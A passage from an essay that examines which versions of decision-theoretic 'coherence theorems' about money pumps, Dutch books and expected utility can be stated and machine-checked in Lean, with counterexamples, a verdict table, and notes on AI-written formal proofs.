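V₁(b) + V₂(x) ≥ V₁(c) + V₂(y)

Adding these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives V₁(a) + V₂(x) ≥ V₁(c) + V₂(z).

Li and colleagues use Lean to check an example showing that Wakker's more basic axioms don't by themselves guarantee measurements as fine as his method needs. The method measures value with a series of equal steps, like the marks on a ruler, and then needs marks that are arbitrarily close together. In the example, the marks are always evenly spaced, like 0, 1, 2 and 3. Li and colleagues present a different main result, that double cancellation doesn't follow from those axioms, and according to their abstract the example violates it. That cannot be right, because the example ranks options by a sum, and they also prove in Lean that every such ranking satisfies double cancellation.

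A different example in the paper does violate double cancellation. It shows that the condition doesn't follow from independence within each component, a weaker result than the one in the abstract. Li and colleagues also report seven checked results that each rule out one way of deriving the condition. They acknowledge that Wakker's full construction might still derive it, but estimate that formalizing the construction would take months.

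The team found a mistake while using Lean, in a condition they had written themselves rather than in Wakker's theorem. The condition was an intermediate step in proving that the functions V are unique up to a common scale and separate starting points. It required the difference in value between two fixed reference points to equal any difference one might name. This fails even for pairs of real numbers that an agent ranks by their sum. If the reference points are 0 and 1, their difference is 1 and can't also be 2. The corrected condition lets the reference points vary, so one can use 0 and 2 instead.

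The audited theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but Li and colleagues explain that this doesn't make them unconditional. In a companion file, for example, they characterize the preferences that rank lotteries by average utility. They prove that such preferences satisfy certain conditions, but assume the harder converse as a named hypothesis. That hypothesis appears in the theorem's statement but not in the list of axioms. The wider codebase contains two axioms of its own, which the audited theorems don't use.

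Some results need no such hypothesis. For instance, the team proved that an ordering has a continuous numerical representation if it has no gaps or endpoints and a countable set of its points can approximate all the others.

### The theorem behind Dutch books and arbitrage

A bookmaker who exploits inconsistent credences and a trader who exploits inconsistent prices rely on the same mathematics. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, proves the connection for finitely many states. Each gamble ξ has a gain or loss ξ(s) in every state s and costs nothing to enter. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

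- No combination of the gambles, in any amounts, has a gain of at least zero in every state and more than zero in some state.
- There is a function g, greater than 0 in every state, such that Σ g(s)·ξ(s) = 0 for every gamble ξ.

Dividing g by the sum of its values gives a probability distribution under which every gamble is fair. The proof takes the geometric argument that gave every state a positive probability in the complete class theorem and applies it to the set of all combinations of the gambles.

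Albanese describes the first condition as the absence of a sure gain, but the formula excludes more than that. Suppose you have a free ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The gain isn't certain, since it may stay dry. But the ticket is fair only if rain has probability 0, so no function g positive in both states satisfies the second condition. The formula correctly excludes this ticket, because it might pay and can't lose you money. If someone entered the verbal version into a proof assistant, the equivalence would be false and no sound proof could establish it.

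The book's opening chapter gives an ordinary written proof of the theorem. The chapter that extends the theorem to trading over many periods has a section on machine verification, where Albanese separates the results that have a certificate from those that don't.

### Proofs written by AI systems

The difficulty of writing proofs probably explains little of the shortage of machine-checked work on money pumps, because AI systems now write many of the proofs published in Lean. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive of 211 completed projects, with more than three million lines of Lean code, that AI agents expand and maintain. According to the projects' own labels, people wrote the proofs in 70, AI systems wrote them in 102, and 39 are mixed. These aren't a random sample of Lean projects, since AI agents search for suitable work to add. AI also wrote all but one page of the paper.

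Some projects are very large. One, on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, has more than 48,000 definitions and results. Ilin cites OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes as an example of a long AI-generated argument that came with a Lean proof, so others could check it before mathematicians fully understood it.

The archive accepts only projects that contain no `sorry` and add nothing to Lean's three standard axioms. These rules would exclude Li's printed examples because of their extra axioms. They wouldn't catch the faulty continuity axiom, because it is part of a definition. As Ilin notes, somebody must also confirm that the formal statement matches the advertised result. The archive has used AI reviewers for this. Most of their reviews approved the submission, while others found problems such as mismatched statements and incomplete results. Nobody has independently measured how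 accurate the reviews are.

A smaller project, Pfaffelhuber's *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026), is closer to money pumps. It studies a game in which a player flips n coins, must set aside at least one that lands heads, and flips the rest again. The player loses if a round produces no heads and wins once every coin has been set aside. If the coins are fair, the chance of winning is one half under every strategy that accepts an immediate win. If heads is more likely than tails, it is best to set aside one coin at a time, unless all the remaining coins land heads.

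Pfaffelhuber chose the question, planned the main arguments and reviewed every edit. Versions of Anthropic's Claude from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 wrote the text and the complete Lean proof under his direction. Lean checked every numbered result, and the proofs use only the standard axioms.

The game, like a money pump, is a series of choices that a player can analyse by working backwards. Many of Gustafsson's and Petersen's arguments concern finite decision trees without chance events, so AI systems could probably formalize them too. Pfaffelhuber put the main statements and the seven definitions they share in two short files, so a reader who accepts those files can leave checking the proofs to Lean.

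## How much of the dispute could a machine-checked proof settle?

A proof assistant can settle any version of the claim about coherence theorems that is written out in full, and several versions have short proofs or small counterexamples. But most of the claims in this dispute are not fully stated. For example, in a discussion of Thornley's essay, he and a critic agreed that this sentence fairly described a theorem: if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Read literally, the sentence is false. The agent that puts survival first meets both conditions in every finite tree whose probabilities it knows, yet it has no expected utility representation. The two seem to have had in mind the complete class theorem, which also assumes a numerical payoff for every outcome.

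### Five things to fix

The claim that agents who can't be money-pumped maximize expected utility is definite only when we specify what the agent ranks, how it chooses, which decision trees it may face, what it foresees, and what counts as a loss. Changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

For example, the plan to take the egg on a red light and the album on a green one is undominated if we compare results under each light, but dominated if the agent ranks plans as lotteries and knows the lights are equally likely. If the agent ranks whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function.

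The choice rule matters most for cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A and will be offered C, then B, then A⁻ (A minus a payment). If the rule permits an option only when the agent prefers no other option to it, none of the four possible results is permitted. Gustafsson therefore considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option X only if some other option is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. This rule excludes A⁻ and permits A, B and C. A naive agent may plan to stop at B, but once it holds B it makes a new plan and pays for A⁻. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences stops at C.

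As an example about the class of trees, *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a game with a hidden whole number, which has infinitely many possible values. You can pass, or you can bet by naming a number. You lose the bet if you name the hidden number and win otherwise. No bet dominates passing, because every bet loses in one possible case, but passing isn't optimal under any prior. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, betting has a higher expected value than passing when the number you name has a probability below one in 1,000,001. Every prior over infinitely many whole numbers gives some number a probability that low. The argument fails if there are only finitely many numbers.

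Whether an agent with incomplete preferences ends up worse off can depend on whether it knows what options it will have later. Suppose it prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't rank X against Z. If it knows that all three are available, it takes X. If it thinks the choice is only between X and Z, it may take Z and then discover that it can swap Z for Y. If it keeps Z, it has something worse than Y, and if it swaps, it has something worse than X, which it could have taken earlier. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses unexpected choices of this kind and assumes transitivity to exclude the problem, although its results for decision trees the agent knows in advance don't need that assumption.

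Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences can choose A, B or C, and can then swap its choice for a slightly worse version of the option it prefers to that choice. It makes the swap, so it always ends up with a worse version of something it could have had for free. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation, because his principle forbids only paying for what you would have kept by refusing every offer, and an agent that began with A may finish with a worse version of B, which it didn't have before. Under a broader definition, which counts every result worse than an available one, the agent is exploited even if it simply takes A.

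### One version written out

The following version, in notation close to Lean's, uses the broader definition of a loss.

```
inductive Tree (O : Type)
  | leaf   (x : O)
  | choice (s t : Tree O)

def reach {O : Type} : Tree O → Set O
  | .leaf x     => {x}
  | .choice s t => reach s ∪ reach t

def better {O : Type} (R : O → O → Prop) (x y : O) : Prop :=
  R x y ∧ ¬ R y x

def Claim (O : Type) : Prop :=
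  ∀ (R : O → O → Prop) (pick : Tree O → Set O),
    (∀ t, (pick t).Nonempty ∧ pick t ⊆ reach t) →
    (∀ t, ∀ y ∈ pick t, ∀ x ∈ reach t, ¬ better R x y) →
    ∃ u : O → ℝ, ∀ x y, better R x y ↔ u x > u y
```

- The three lines that define `Tree` say that a tree is either a single outcome, drawn from a collection O, or a choice between two smaller trees. Every tree is therefore finite and contains no chance events.
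- The three lines that define `reach` collect the outcomes in a tree. A single outcome gives itself, and a choice gives everything in either branch.
- The two lines that define `better` derive strict preference from weak preference R in the usual way.
- The first two lines of `Claim` introduce any agent, described by its preferences R and its choice rule `pick`. The rule maps a whole tree to the outcomes the agent may end up with. The agent therefore knows every offer in advance, and options it has turned down may influence what it does later.
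- The line with `Nonempty` says that the agent always ends up with something, and that the tree offers it.
- The next line rules out losses: the agent never ends up with y if it could have had an x that it strictly prefers.
- The last line is the conclusion. Some function u gives each outcome a real number, and the agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number.

The conclusion treats gaps as ties, so relabelling an agent's indifferences as gaps cannot refute the claim. It is also weaker than an expected utility representation, which would also rank lotteries. The claim is still false. Let O contain A (the egg with a dollar), A⁻ (the egg alone) and B (the album), and let the agent accept any outcome unless the tree contains one it prefers. The agent never loses, but u would have to give B the same number as both A and A⁻ while giving A a higher number than A⁻, which is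 impossible.

The two hypotheses do imply that strict preferences never run in a circle. If they did, then in a tree containing only the outcomes in the circle, the agent would prefer another outcome to any it accepted, so none would be safe to accept. Conversely, if there is no circle, every finite tree contains an outcome to which the agent prefers no other outcome in the tree, and the agent can aim for that one.

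With three more hypotheses, the claim becomes a theorem for finitely many outcomes. One is Separability: on entering a smaller tree, the agent may end up with exactly what it would accept if that tree were the whole problem. Another is that an agent offered just two options may take either unless it prefers one. The third, which resembles one of Gustafsson's premises, is that a lack of preference that survives making one option worse also survives making the other worse. If no numbers fit an agent's strict preferences, those preferences contain at least one of three patterns, and each pattern has a tree where every first move can lead to a loss:

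- X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X: offer all three.
- X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, but no preference between X and Z: offer Y, or a later choice between X and Z. Y is worse than X, and the later choice may end in Z, which is worse than Y.
- A ≻ A⁻, but no preference between B and either of them: offer a later choice between A and B⁻, or a later choice between A⁻ and B. The agent may end up with B⁻ or A⁻, although B and A were both available at the start.

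The last tree has the same structure as the puzzle about the safari and the diving holiday. It needs the fourth option, B⁻, because with only A, A⁻ and B, an agent that satisfies Separability can avoid every loss by moving towards A whenever A is still available.

Anyone who proves such a theorem should also show that some agent satisfies its hypotheses. This check would have exposed the faulty continuity axiom in Li's Lean code. An agent that gives every outcome a number and accepts any outcome with the highest number available satisfies all the hypotheses here.

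### Eight versions and their verdicts

These verdicts rest on ordinary written proofs and examples, not on machine-checked ones.

| Version | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that no forcing pump can exploit has complete preferences | Refuted | Known finite trees. Gustafsson derives completeness by adding Separability and other premises |
| An agent that never ends up with a dominated outcome in a known finite tree has an expected utility representation | Refuted | The egg-and-album agent needs to remember what it turned down; the agent that puts survival first doesn't |
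| Some choice rule avoids every dominated outcome if and only if strict preferences never run in a circle | Proved | Known finite trees without chance events |
| An agent that avoids every dominated outcome and satisfies Separability ranks outcomes as if by utility, with gaps counted as ties | Proved | Finitely many outcomes, no chance events, and the two other hypotheses above |
| With utilities given, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior | Proved | Finitely many states and policies, and the agent can randomize |
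| With outcomes only partly ranked, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior and some utility function | Refuted | Fails even with one decision and two states |
| A sophisticated agent that violates independence will make an avoidable payment in some tree | Proved for reversals | Mixing must reverse a strict preference, and the reversed preference must survive a small payment |
| Committing in advance to complete preferences is never worse when future trades are uncertain | Refuted for rankings without ties, otherwise open | Agents that don't look ahead when they trade |

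*Let's look for coherence theorems* suggests that the complete class theorem proves the version with partly ranked outcomes for single-turn games, and leaves games of bounded length open. But that theorem needs numerical payoffs, and without them the following game is a counterexample. You choose one of five actions without knowing whether a hidden light is red or green. Getting nothing is worse than every other outcome, and you can't rank any version of the egg against any version of the album.

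| Action | Result if red | Result if green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg | Album |
| 2 | Album | Album |
| 3 | Egg | Egg and $1 |
| 4 | Egg and $2 | Nothing |
| 5 | Nothing | Album and $1 |

No action dominates action 1. Actions 2 and 3 each replace one of its results with something you can't rank against it, and actions 4 and 5 each give you nothing under one light. But no prior and utility function make action 1 optimal. If both lights have some chance of occurring, the egg must be worth at least as much as the album for action 1 to match action 2, and the album must be worth at least as much as the egg and a dollar for it to match action 3. These conditions can't both hold if the dollar adds value. If red is certain, action 4 is better than action 1, and if green is certain, action 5 is better. A game with one turn has bounded length, so this example answers the question the essay left open.

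The version about commitment also has a small counterexample. Suppose an agent treats each offer as its last, can't rank versions of A against versions of B, and keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer. It will face one of two sequences, but doesn't know which:

- It holds A and can swap it for B, which ends the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B⁺.
- It holds B and can swap it for A, which ends the trading. If it refuses, it can swap B for A⁺.

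This agent keeps what it has and never ends up with a dominated outcome. An agent committed to ranking B above A takes B in the first sequence when it could have had B⁺, and one committed to ranking A above B makes the same mistake in the second. An agent with a complete ranking that ties A with B avoids both mistakes if it keeps what it has in a tie. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts is a sketch, not yet a proof, of how a shortsighted agent could always find a suitable commitment.

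### Checking the three-option case by enumeration

A computer can refute `Claim` for A, A⁻ and B by listing cases. R holds for four of the nine ordered pairs of options, namely each option with itself and A with A⁻. Trees can be of any size, but this choice rule depends only on which outcomes a tree contains. Three options give seven possible menus, so checking these covers every tree.

| Outcomes in the tree | What the agent may end up with |
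|---|---|
| Any single outcome (three menus) | That outcome |
| A and A⁻ | A |
| A and B | A or B |
| A⁻ and B | A⁻ or B |
| A, A⁻ and B | A or B |

Every row has at least one permitted outcome, and no permitted outcome is worse than another outcome in the same row. The program then lists the 13 ways to rank three options with ties allowed. None of them puts A above A⁻ and ties B with both, so no function u exists. Lean's `decide` command can carry out finite checks like these.

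The program can also check that the agent can follow this rule one move at a time. At each node, the agent needs to know what the tree offered at the start and what is still available, which gives 19 combinations. In two of them, only A⁻ is left although A was once available. The agent can always avoid both, because whenever an acceptable outcome is still available, at least one branch leads to it. In 16 of the other 17, the agent accepts the same outcomes as an agent with no memory would. The exception is the second node of the souring pump, where only A⁻ and B are still available. The agent accepts only B there, and it does not prefer A⁻ to B.

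The same program can go through every transitive relation on three options in which each option is at least as good as itself. There are 29, of which 13 are complete. In ten of the other 16, treating the gaps as ties gives a complete ranking with the same strict preferences. The remaining six have the pattern of the egg and the album, with the options in different roles.

Some of the other versions would take more work. The complete class theorem needs the separation of convex sets, which Lean's mathematical library already covers, and a further argument to give every state a positive probability. Petersen's results for trees with chance events rely on a theorem by Richard Bradley that describes an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions. Someone would have to formalize or assume that theorem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reason about nodes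 that an agent can reach without choosing irrationally, so a formal version of their argument needs a definition of irrational choice or axioms for it. The open version about commitment needs a complete written proof before anyone can formalize it.

### What deserves the name "coherence theorem"?

A formal proof can't settle what its result should be called. The commenter who compared Thornley's title to denying that there are voting impossibility theorems had a reasonable point about ordinary usage. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of conditions, such as having no dictator. Many people reject one of the conditions but still call his result an impossibility theorem.

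Another commenter replied that the sceptic about voting would sometimes be right. If somebody cited Arrow's theorem to predict that every electoral system will be badly defective, it would be reasonable to ask whether approval voting is an exception, since its voters mark every candidate they find acceptable instead of ranking them. The commenter admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because people already know approval voting is decent, and nobody can point to a comparable AI system.

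Another defence of the usual name is that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, often because they are part of a definition. On this view, Thornley should have asked people to mention completeness instead of accusing them of an error. He answered that mentioning it would have taken only a few words. He also collected eight passages that use the term as he does, or state the same claim in other words, and said that his objection doesn't depend on the word "coherence".

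In an older technical usage, "coherent" describes agents, whether or not they maximize anything. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, describe individual coherence as avoiding strategies that expose a player to arbitrage. In that sense, an agent that has incomplete preferences but remembers what it turned down can be coherent. The name "coherence theorem" is harmless if a writer states the assumptions next to it, but it is misleading when a forecast about all advanced agents relies on a theorem that covers only some of them.

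### A requirement of rationality or a prediction?

Gustafsson's argument for completeness has ten premises, or eight if we assume the rule of precaution directly. A proof assistant could check that the conclusion follows from them. It could also show that Separability is not redundant, by verifying an example of an agent that satisfies all the other premises but violates Separability. It could not show that Separability is true, because the premise would appear in the file as a hypothesis about an undefined word such as "irrational".

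When Thornley and Gustafsson discussed this, Thornley said that he needed to deny only a prediction, namely that the choices of sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. The prediction is false if any such agent remembers what it turned down. Gustafsson answered that avoiding money pumps can't by itself be a reason to adopt Thornley's policy, because completing one's preferences avoids them too. Thornley replied that Gustafsson had the argument backwards, because people infer complete preferences from an agent's avoiding losses, and that inference is poor if there is another way to avoid them.

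Gustafsson also saw no reason why judging options by their consequences should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* reads Separability as an assumption about memory, but his objection doesn't depend on machines forgetting anything. He thinks an agent choosing between A⁻ and B has no reason to care that it once turned down A. Whether a trained system would care is an empirical question. If developers reward systems only for what they can still achieve at each step, the prediction might hold even if Gustafsson is wrong about rationality. But training that covers whole sequences of choices could teach a system to use its history, and then the prediction would fail even if he is right.

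### Do small, known trees resemble an agent's real situation?

A counterexample of any size, even one with only three options, can refute a claim about every agent and every tree. There is also good reason to let the agent know the tree, because a loss caused by an unexpected offer may show only that the agent lacked information. *On Money-Pump Arguments* raises a similar objection to traders who can look ahead when their victims can't.

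But people who forecast how AI will behave care about typical environments, which are large and only partly known. One commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* described someone who turns down a first suitor, finds every later one worse, and refuses them all because of Thornley's policy. If this person can't rank staying single against marrying, the policy has avoided a dominated result, as intended, but it may have been a poor guide for someone who didn't know who would come next.

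The same commenter guessed that counterexamples become rarer as environments become more complex. If an agent's preferences are simple compared with the world it acts in, its undominated strategies should mostly come close to maximizing utility. For instance, an agent that can't compare energy collected at different times can avoid being dominated by doing very well at a single moment and badly at all others. This strategy helps less when the agent has fewer goals it can't compare.

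The essay's author doubted this, because adding irrelevant rules can make a game as complicated as one likes without removing the counterexample. There are also often infinitely many strategies, so "mostly" has no meaning until somebody chooses a way to measure sets of them. The commenter had in mind worlds like ours, where simple laws make even a simple goal hard to pursue, not games with pointless rules. That may well be the right distinction, but nobody in the discussion found a definition that captures it, so there is not yet a statement for a proof assistant to check.
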